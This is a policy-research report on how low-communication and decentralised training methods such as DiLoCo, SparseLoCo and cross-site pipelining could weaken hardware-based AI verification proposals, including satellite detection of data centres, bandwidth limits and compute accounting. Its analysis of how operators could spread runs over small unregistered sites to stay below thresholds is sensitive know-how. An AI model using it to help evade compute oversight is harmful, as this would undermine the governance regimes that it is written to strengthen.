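# How changes in distributed training could undermine AI verification proposals

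## What AI verification proposals check and what they take for granted

AI verification means checking whether a company or state follows agreed rules on AI development, rather than taking its word for it. Some domestic laws already impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but international limits exist only as proposals, which borrow heavily from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that a state may be unwilling to restrain its own AI programme if it cannot trust its rivals to restrain theirs.

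Most proposals start from the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, gives two reasons. The first is that frontier training needs a huge amount of computing power, which has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and activity on that scale is detectable. The second is that data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of a model, take up little physical space and leave much less for an inspector to find.

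How well a hardware check works depends on how closely it matches the way training uses hardware, and that is changing. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that many proposals assume frontier training requires large, detectable clusters, which are sets of chips joined into one machine by fast connections. Understanding where this assumption comes from, and which others accompany it, requires knowing what the chips do during training.

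### The conventional training step

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training finds good values for them by repeating one step many thousands of times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual for training on clusters, divides the step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss function measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimiser step then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and training moves on to the next batch.

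Recent training runs use batches of about 4 to 60 million tokens. Meta's first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or about 350,000 steps.

No single accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU) can train a large model. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, which together with the parameter and its gradient take up 16 bytes. By Hugging Face's figures, a model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes of memory before it has processed any text, while Nvidia's H100 has 80. The work has to be split across accelerators, and large runs combine three main ways of doing this.

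Data parallelism splits each batch of text among chips, or groups of chips, that each hold a full copy of the model. The copies compute different gradients because they process different text, so the chips average the gradients in an exchange called an AllReduce. Each copy then applies the same update and ends the step with the same weights. Repeating this exchange at every step keeps the cluster synchronized, but it also lets one slow chip or link delay all the others. In a common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest just before it needs them.

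Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrices inside a layer. Each chip computes part of the layer's result, and the chips must combine these parts before the calculation can continue. The online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, in its chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, places these exchanges on the critical path, so any delay holds up everything after it. Pipeline parallelism requires much less communication. Each chip handles a block of consecutive layers and passes its intermediate results to the next chip, though chips can sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

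The need for fast connections follows from a short calculation in How To Scale Your Model. Under data parallelism, the time a chip spends on arithmetic shrinks as its share of the batch shrinks. The time it spends exchanging gradients stays the same, because the gradient is as large as the model however little text went into it. Let B be the tokens in a batch, X the number of chips, S the speed of one chip and W the bandwidth of its connections. The chips stay busy only if

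B / X > S / W.

For Google's TPU v5p, with S at 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and W at 1.8 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, each chip needs at least 2,550 tokens per step. If the links were a thousand times slower, each chip would need 2.55 million tokens, and even a 60-million-token batch would keep only about 23 chips busy. This is why people usually picture training as thousands of chips in one building. But the calculation assumes that the chips exchange full gradients at every step. Low-communication training doesn't meet this assumption, because sites work alone for many steps between compressed updates.

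### Counting the work, and telling kinds of work apart

Rules on training usually refer to its total computation, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass needs twice as many matrix multiplications, one set for the gradients of the weights and another for the signal that travels back to earlier layers, which adds four. For Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the product is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. How To Scale Your Model reckons that 18,823 TPU v5p chips running at half their peak speed could do this in about 17 days.

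The formula lets a verifier calculate total operations from the model size and amount of data the operator declares, then compare the result with an estimate based on the chips used and how long they ran. But the formula counts only the operations the model requires. Operators often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them in the backward pass. 6ND leaves out this extra work, but a counter on the chip would include it.

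The steps above describe pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a procedure scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the work is therefore generating text, and the training data do not exist until the model has written them. Rahman regards pretraining as the most communication-heavy phase and the other phases as easier to distribute. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token, with no gradient exchange or optimiser step. The same accelerators can run pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, so a verifier who wants to allow inference and restrict training has to tell them apart by what the chips do.

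### The main families of methods

The modern line of proposals begins with *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which assumes that an operator would break a rule only if it could still appear compliant. Under the proposed scheme, firmware on each accelerator would save a fingerprint, at random moments, of the piece of the model in its memory. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights, and inspectors would rerun selected segments to check whether they produce the saved fingerprints. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up an unknown stock.

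Inspectors under this scheme check a sample of chips, and one incriminating chip is enough to catch a run. Larger runs require far fewer inspections. For an operator with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) within a month would take about 24,300 inspections a year, compared with 60 for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The scheme also depends on chips updating their pieces of the model after every gradient exchange. Each chip therefore always holds a current result of the run, and its fingerprint can serve as evidence of the run's history.

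Baker and colleagues put the whole problem into four questions, which they number as subgoals:

- 1A: did the declared training or inference happen as declared?
- 1B: does it comply with the rules?
- 2A: are declared clusters also doing undeclared work?
- 2B: are there undeclared clusters, or large scattered collections of chips?

They then describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle be used to answer all four questions. A regime is about as strong as its weakest answer, since an operator who wants to cheat would do so on the question where it is least likely to be caught.

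Other overviews organize the field differently. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start from policy goals: locating chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a model evaluation is genuine. They expect most of the technical mechanisms to need years of development, but think that giving inspectors physical access can often substitute for them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some need little or nothing from the suspected state, some need its consent, and some depend on rules about advanced hardware. Methods that work from a distance rely most on what a site looks like from outside, so they are the most vulnerable to changes in how sites are built.

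*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds a good deal of overlap. On-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations each appear in seven proposals, satellite surveillance in six, limits on bandwidth or latency in five, and re-running declared work in three. The table below groups the technical methods by the assumption each depends on.

| Family | What the verifier checks | What it takes for granted | Change that tests it |
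|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and registering clusters | Satellite images, grid records, chip registries | Large runs need large, visible sites | Training across many smaller sites |
| Compute accounting | Declared work against what the chips could have done | Operations are countable in a common unit | Low-precision formats, unfamiliar chips |
| Connection limits | Bandwidth into and out of groups of chips | Training cannot do without fast connections | Rare, compressed exchanges |
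| Workload recognition | Power draw, chip counters | Training has a recognisable rhythm | Asynchronous updates, new layouts |
| Re-execution and proofs | Samples from a declared run | The same computation gives nearly the same result | Mixed hardware, new number formats |
| Controls built into chips | Signed logs, locations, licences | Chip makers cooperate and their security holds | New makers and designs |

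The table omits whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work because they rely on people, and the arrangement of the chips affects them only indirectly. According to Baker and colleagues, the strength of these methods depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal or practised at lying those accomplices are.

Some of these assumptions are more fragile than others, even among methods that recognise training by its power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the alternation between computing and communicating that a synchronised cluster produces. Asynchronous training, in which groups of chips proceed without waiting for one another, scored much lower on two of its three decision rules than on the third. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a single Nvidia H200 and found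 that the optimiser update made training especially recognisable. That signal should depend less on how chips communicate, although an experiment on one chip cannot show what a meter would detect from a whole building.

### Three kinds of failure

To say that distributed training "breaks" verification can mean three quite different things.

A method may stop working because the signal it relies on has disappeared. The search for hidden sites is the clearest candidate, since Koopmanschap and Barten judge that detection gets sharply worse below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, the scale at which a facility stops looking different from ordinary commercial buildings. In other cases the signal remains but the method takes more work. Shavit's sampling scheme, for example, would still catch smaller runs, but only with hundreds of times as many inspections. A method may also need recalibration, because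 the signal remains and takes about as much work to check, but the verifier's standard for judging it is no longer right. Re-execution always allows some tolerance, since hardware noise makes even two honest repetitions diverge, and a tolerance that suits one type of chip may be wrong for another.

The boundaries between these three are not sharp. A rising cost becomes a breakdown once no inspectorate could pay it. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the computation threshold at which a policy stops being effective. Recalibration, seemingly the mildest of the three, requires a verifier who knows that something has changed, and a detector tuned to last year's training methods can miss newer ones without any sign that it is failing.

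How much a failure matters also depends on whether other methods check the same thing. Losing power-based recognition at a declared site would matter less if inspectors could still re-run the declared work. Undeclared clusters have fewer such backups. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals focus on keeping known chips within the rules and give less attention to finding unknown ones. Technical work can have the same emphasis. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which designs a device for recording a cluster's network traffic, addresses subgoals 1A and 2A but excludes undeclared computing from its scope.

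### Proposals that already expect change

Not every verification proposal assumes that training happens in a single giant data centre. Shavit's 2023 scheme samples chips rather than buildings, so Shavit stated that it still applies when an operator splits its chips across several data centres, provided they are high-end chips. The scheme does depend on large runs being impractical on consumer chips with slow connections. If that changed, Shavit expected that regulators might need an entirely different approach, such as monitoring data centres or the high-capacity switches that link chips together.

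Baker and colleagues define a large-scale cluster to include thousands of high-end chips under one controller, even when the chips are in many locations. This definition brings scattered hardware within the verifier's remit, but finding that hardware is harder. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training will let many sites act as one. Distributed training also undermines the case for exempting small facilities from monitoring. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and they count advances in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

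*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the most deliberate attempt to account for distributed training. The first of its four pessimistic assumptions is that training across distant data centres will work with minimal loss of efficiency, so oversight has to reach small sites as well as large ones. The paper still concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, though not today. Its preferred route relies on purpose-built verification hardware inside data centres and a mutually trusted facility for confidential checks. This would work even at sites too small to notice from orbit, provided the verifier knows they exist.

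A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) requires registration of very small clusters, explicitly to make distributed training harder. Rahman argues that newer algorithms have already made this provision outdated, and proposes amending it to account for memory as well as speed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) instead focuses on what inspectors could quickly fit to existing data centres. Network taps would record the evidence, and isolated machines would recompute random samples of it.

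Nearly all the changes these proposals account for concern where the chips are. None of the four assumptions in Harack and colleagues covers asynchronous updates, number formats or a wider mix of accelerators, nor does Scher and Thiergart's list of core difficulties.

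## How one training run can be spread over distant sites

Two sites that each hold a copy of a model can train it together over a slow link if they synchronise less often, send less data each time, or keep working while the data is in transit. Recent methods combine all three. They mainly change the traffic between sites, while chips within a site still exchange data at every step.

### Local SGD and DiLoCo

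The simplest way to reduce communication is to synchronise less often. In data parallelism, each worker is a group of chips with its own copy of the model, and the workers normally average their gradients at every step. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) analyses local SGD (stochastic gradient descent), in which each worker takes H steps alone on its own data, then the workers average their weights and all continue from the average. With H = 1, this is ordinary data-parallel training.

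The danger is that the workers drift so far apart between averages that the average is a poor model. Stich proved that the mean squared distance between the workers' weights and their average is at most

4η²G²H²,

where η is the step size and G is a bound on the size of the gradients. Drift grows with H but shrinks with the step size, which falls over the course of training. Take T steps, K workers and a batch of b examples per worker. As long as H stays below a limit proportional to √(T / Kb), K workers still progress about K times as fast as one. The proof covers only strongly convex problems, in which the loss forms a single bowl. A neural network's loss has a much more complicated shape, so the case for using the method on language models rests on experiments.

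Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, supplied the best-known ones. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, adds a second optimiser on top of local training. One round has four steps:

1. Each of k workers copies the shared weights θ.
2. Each worker trains alone for H inner steps on its own share of the data, using a variant of Adam, and ends with weights θᵢ.
3. The workers average the differences between their starting and finishing weights: Δ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ).
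4. An outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and computes new shared weights: θ′ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ).

DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each earlier update into the next, so movement in a consistent direction builds up. Simply subtracting Δ would give the plain average of the workers' weights, and plain averaging did worse in the team's tests.

In the main experiment, eight workers continued training a partly trained model of 150 million parameters for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. The team scored the results by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Conventional training with the same data and computation reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. Conventional training with eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Increasing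 H, the number of steps between exchanges, from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

These were small models, none above 400 million parameters, and using more than eight workers brought little further gain. Larger experiments have since measured how much efficiency is lost by adding workers. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, going from one worker to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5.

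### Fragments, overlap and compression

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak. When a round ends, every worker sends a full set of weight differences at once and waits for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) spreads this burst out by dividing the model's layers into fragments that are synchronised at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the workers synchronise one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still goes 100 steps between exchanges, but workers send only half the weight differences at a time.

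Workers also keep training while a fragment is in transit. A worker sends its differences, trains for a few more steps, and blends the averaged fragment into its current weights when it arrives. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, though the team advises limiting them to five because longer ones save little time. The delay seems to be safe only when workers synchronize the model in fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to overlap training and communication without fragments. A model with 1.5 billion parameters became unstable and diverged within about 900 steps on one group of settings and 500 on another.

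The last way to reduce traffic is to compress what the workers send. Quantisation does this by storing each number in fewer bits. Streaming DiLoCo uses four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, which rounds each difference to a power of two. The workers still use 32-bit precision to add up the differences they receive. In a test with a billion parameters and 250 billion tokens, the full method and conventional training both ended with a loss of 2.45, but the full method exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 for conventional training. That test had only two workers. When four workers shared the same total amount of data, a similar model did slightly worse, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.48.

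With sparsification, workers send only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found that this hurt the model more than rounding did. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) made it work at a much larger scale in *Covenant-72B* with a method called SparseLoCo, which relies on error feedback. Each worker records what it did not send and adds most of it to the next update, so that small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send.

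SparseLoCo compresses the data each site sends by a factor of about 146. It divides the weights into chunks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest differences from each chunk. Each difference takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the chunk, so a chunk takes 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 differences at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits.

### A worked bandwidth example

The average rate at which a site must send data is

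R = N × b / (H × t),

where N is the number of parameters, b the bits sent for each, H the number of steps between exchanges and t the duration of a step. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, 16-bit updates and 10-second steps. A site that synchronises at every step has to send 1.6 trillion bits every 10 seconds, or 160 Gbit/s. At H = 100 the rate falls to 1.6 Gbit/s, and with 4-bit updates to 0.4 Gbit/s. That last figure is only about seven times the 60 Mbit/s that Epoch AI gives as a typical upload speed for a home connection.

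The formula assumes that traffic flows evenly through the whole round, which is roughly true of Streaming DiLoCo but not of the original DiLoCo. A site using the original on a 1.6 Gbit/s link would train for 1,000 seconds, then wait another 1,000 seconds while it sent its update. The formula also counts only one copy of the update, travelling one way. In a common scheme that passes data around a ring of n sites, each site sends 2(n − 1)/n copies, which is one copy for two sites and 1.75 for eight.

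The required rate depends on step time as much as on the method. If an operator doubles the chips at every site and keeps the batch size the same, each step takes about half as long, so the required rate doubles. The formula leaves out network overheads and any extra training needed to make up for lost quality.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues simulated a similar case, with 100 billion parameters, steps of 4.9 seconds and H = 100 for the DiLoCo variants. They calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time:

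| Method | Gbit/s between sites |
|---|---|
| Synchronising at every step | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 49 |
| DiLoCo with fragments | 11 |
| Fragments and overlap | 5.2 |
| Fragments, overlap and 4-bit updates | 1.1 |

For 4.9-second steps, the formula gives about 330 Gbit/s for the first row and 0.8 Gbit/s for the last, so it is a reasonable guide. DiLoCo, in the second row, sends a hundredth of the data but still needs an eighth of the bandwidth, because it sends the data in bursts and the chips sit idle while the data travels.

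Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they do less computing relative to the data that sites must exchange. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 35 billion parameters per token, but the sites have to synchronise all 671 billion. Even so, in the team's simulation the chips stayed almost fully busy at 4 Gbit/s, whereas conventional training needed about 1,000 Gbit/s for the same result.

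### Placing different layers at different sites

All of these methods require every site to hold the whole model, so a site with a few consumer graphics cards can't take part. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.6 terabytes of memory. DiLoCo adds further copies for the outer optimiser, though a site can keep those in ordinary memory.

Pipeline parallelism removes this requirement if each site, rather than each chip, holds a block of layers. The intermediate results, called activations, then travel between sites, and gradients return along the same route. A large H does not reduce this traffic, because no site can finish a step without the others.

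The amount of data sent between sites depends on the batch size and the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers. A model as wide as Covenant-72B sends 8,192 numbers per token. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 16-bit values and 10-second steps, about 52 Gbit/s would cross each boundary between sites in each direction.

Epoch AI explains that communication takes up a smaller share of training time in larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data crossing each boundary but quadruples the computation. SWARM, a 2023 system for pipeline training on unreliable machines, relies on this relationship. Pluralis Research also found a way to shrink the activations by up to 100 times by confining them to a small set of directions. In the example above, a 100-fold reduction would cut the traffic to about 0.5 Gbit/s, close to the figure for compressed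 DiLoCo.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a public run of this kind, built on SWARM, for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. *Agora* (2026) describes a later run that trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer GPUs, with a small number run by the organisers. The loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run even though machines kept failing.

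Training Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND estimate, a small amount by current standards. The run matters for verification because a rule that counts only data-centre chips, or only sites with enough memory for a whole model, would have missed most of the machines involved.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo send little data but still keep the workers in step, so a failure at one site can stall the rest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed this dependence, mainly to make training more reliable. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips suffers a failure about every 26 seconds.

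The system divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own data and never waits for the others. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors and needs no accelerators, holds the shared weights. The team divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronised each one every 24 steps, so that one fragment was due at every step. The exchange works like this:

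1. After each step, a learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, called the quorum.
3. It then waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that slower learners can join in.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, merges the versions and applies an outer optimiser step.
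5. It sends out the new fragment. Each learner replaces its own version when the new one arrives, without stopping its training.

The grace window uses only time that would otherwise go to waste. The team allowed two training steps for each exchange, so the spare time is

2 × (time per step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise).

The window may take up a fixed fraction of this. The synchroniser waits, but the learners never do.

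Learners that run at different speeds will have done different amounts of work by the time a fragment is due. The synchroniser therefore gives each learner's contribution the weight

tokens × (tokens / steps).

The first factor increases with the amount of data processed, and the second increases with batch size, because larger batches give less noisy gradients. A slow learner that completes half as many steps with full batches gets half the normal weight. A learner that has lost half its chips, and so completes the usual number of steps with half-sized batches, gets a quarter of the normal weight.

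The learners' updates point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged, and the average gets shorter as learners join. The merging rule therefore averages the updates' lengths and directions separately for most of the model, which noticeably improved results with 16 learners.

After a short interruption, a learner resumes with slightly outdated weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. If the interruption was long, it copies the current state from a healthy learner instead. The result of a run therefore depends on which learners reported in time, although the system can log these events and replay the run exactly.

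This design also lets one run use different kinds of chip. The team trained a model of 2 billion parameters on eight learners, four on each of two generations of Google's TPU. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation artificially. The table shows the share of time spent on useful work and the average benchmark scores:

| Rule for synchronising | Useful time | Text score | Vision score |
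|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the synchroniser usually merged one learner's work at a time, and the resulting model was worse. With the window, the system lost no time and almost no quality. An operator can therefore use older chips alongside new ones, which undermines the assumption that a large run uses identical hardware. However, both types of chip here were Google's, and the slower type was not much slower.

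The results on hardware failure come from simulations. The team used thousands of real chips at most, and imitated the failures of a much larger system by removing parts of the run on a simulated schedule. With 1.2 million simulated chips, eight learners spent 88% of their time on useful training. A conventional run that could shrink after failures and grow back spent 58%, and one that could not spent 27%.

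Model quality held up well. With those failures, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the conventional run. The team also ran separate tests without failures on dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. At every size, text scores were within a point of conventional training and vision scores were 0.8 to 2.1 points lower. The team published no such comparison for models above 9 billion parameters, which is far below frontier scale.

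Four-bit updates raised the loss by only 0.09%. Two-bit updates raised it by 32% and one-bit updates by 83%, increases the team considered unacceptable. Four bits may not be the minimum for other methods. Covenant-72B also used two-bit values, but sent only the largest differences and saved the rest for later rounds. A verifier who based a bandwidth limit on the four-bit result would have set it too high to constrain Covenant-72B's method.

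The team also ran one real test over long distances, training a model of 12 billion parameters with eight learners spread across the United States. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that the learners were in four regions joined by links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Each exchange fitted within a single training step, so the run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same place.

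Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the 20-fold comparison somewhat contrived, because they gave the conventional run no extra bandwidth, which a company planning a large run across several sites would provide. The more useful result is that distance barely slowed the new method. A chart in the announcement shows 0.84 Gbit/s for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gbit/s for conventional training, but those numbers come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres.

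### Company campuses, volunteer networks and small sites

Very different kinds of operator can use these techniques. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two cases that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute the chips and no central body is in charge. A third case, in which one operator uses many small sites that it has not registered, is especially important for verification.

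Companies have already trained frontier models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, but note that the distances between the sites are not public. Companies usually split training this way because it is easier to find one gigawatt of electricity in each of ten places than ten gigawatts in one. Epoch AI says Microsoft and Google are building gigawatt-scale data centres linked for such training.

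Companies on this scale can lay or lease dedicated fibre, so they may not need low-communication methods at all. A volunteer would struggle to get the 160 Gbit/s in the worked example, but a company with a fibre link between two campuses would not. Spreading a run makes each site smaller, but a gigawatt campus is still easy to find. A verifier would find it harder to tell which campuses are being used to train the same model.

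Volunteer networks have published far more about their methods, but their runs are much smaller. The largest published so far appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Two earlier runs, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B, used about 6 × 10²² and 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP respectively, based on the token counts that Lidin and colleagues list. Epoch AI's range for the earlier runs goes up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so Covenant-72B's lead in computation is less certain than its lead in model size. The later Pluralis-8B used about a twentieth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

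Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run without approval. Participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 inner steps, and then exchanged compressed updates through commercial cloud storage, with no direct connections to one another. A validator tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model, chose up to 20 updates per round, and rewarded contributors through a blockchain. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 per round.

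Exchanges took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the connection limits as 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads per participant, but these limits are hard to reconcile with 70-second exchanges. Even after 146-fold compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten. The times roughly agree if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, which would mean several Gbit/s per site. Anyone using this run to decide how much bandwidth a verifier should allow would first need to know whether the limits were per participant or per GPU.

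The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, including one of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). The two models used different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of decentralisation. The result is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a sound model of this size. Because Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, the comparison provides little evidence about whether such training could produce a competitive model today.

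Each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, partly because every site had to hold the whole model. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have 160 chips, while the largest data centres at the end of 2025 housed about 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI also estimated that the biggest decentralised runs before Covenant-72B had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models.

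Reinforcement learning suits volunteers better, because separate machines can generate the training text. In the asynchronous version, these machines use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so they can keep working while they receive new weights. Prime Intellect, a company that organises decentralised runs, trained INTELLECT-2 this way on more than 800 machines, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating text used four times as much computation as those updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues point to later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause.

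No one has published a run in which one operator trained a frontier model across many small, unregistered sites. Kryś and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud providers to stay below a reporting threshold. They conclude that low-communication methods make this much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

The published runs show that parts of such an effort would work. Covenant-72B trained a fairly large model on sites with as few as eight chips, far below the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect facilities to become hard to detect. A single operator would also avoid some of the volunteers' problems, since it could choose its own hardware and wouldn't need to check for dishonest contributions. But nobody has demonstrated the same approach with hundreds or thousands of sites. Covenant-72B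 combined at most 20 updates in a round, and Decoupled DiLoCo at most 16. In both DiLoCo studies that varied the number of workers while holding total data fixed, using more workers produced a slightly worse model.

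## Finding and registering the clusters

The effectiveness of a rule that makes operators register large clusters depends on how likely the verifier is to find unregistered ones. The verifier is likely to find a frontier data centre but unlikely to find a room with a few servers, and low-communication training lets such rooms contribute to a large run.

### How large sites come to light

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds and measures sites for its public database of AI data centres. The search usually begins with a news story, company announcement or older database that narrows the location to a town or county. Analysts then look through satellite images of the area. For example, after press reports placed new Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land in Madison County and recognised the buildings on it as similar to those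 at an Amazon site in Indiana.

From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, apart from the equipment around it: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Cooling is especially revealing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the size of the chillers makes them hard to hide, and they also show roughly how much computing goes on inside. The estimate starts from

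IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. Analysts infer the capacity of a unit from the number and size of its fans. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

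Epoch AI believes 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated its power at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

Images also let outsiders check what operators say about sites they have announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with the builder's claims at a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines when the company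 had been offered permits for 15. Outsiders could also estimate the site's grid capacity from its substations. The local utility had published the expected capacity of one new substation, and a second of similar size suggested another 150 MW, which an announcement by the utility supported.

The same report expresses much less confidence about finding unknown sites. Ordinary satellite images show only the outside of a building, and even a very large data centre can look too generic to recognise without a prior lead. Smaller ones may occupy existing offices or industrial buildings. Thermal imaging could help because a working data centre gives off a great deal of heat. A commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 can resolve details down to 3.5 metres, but the report treats thermal detection as a subject for future research.

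On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The group relies mainly on public sources and has concentrated on the United States, so its coverage doesn't measure what states could find. The database is missing many sites below 100 MW, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling even though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

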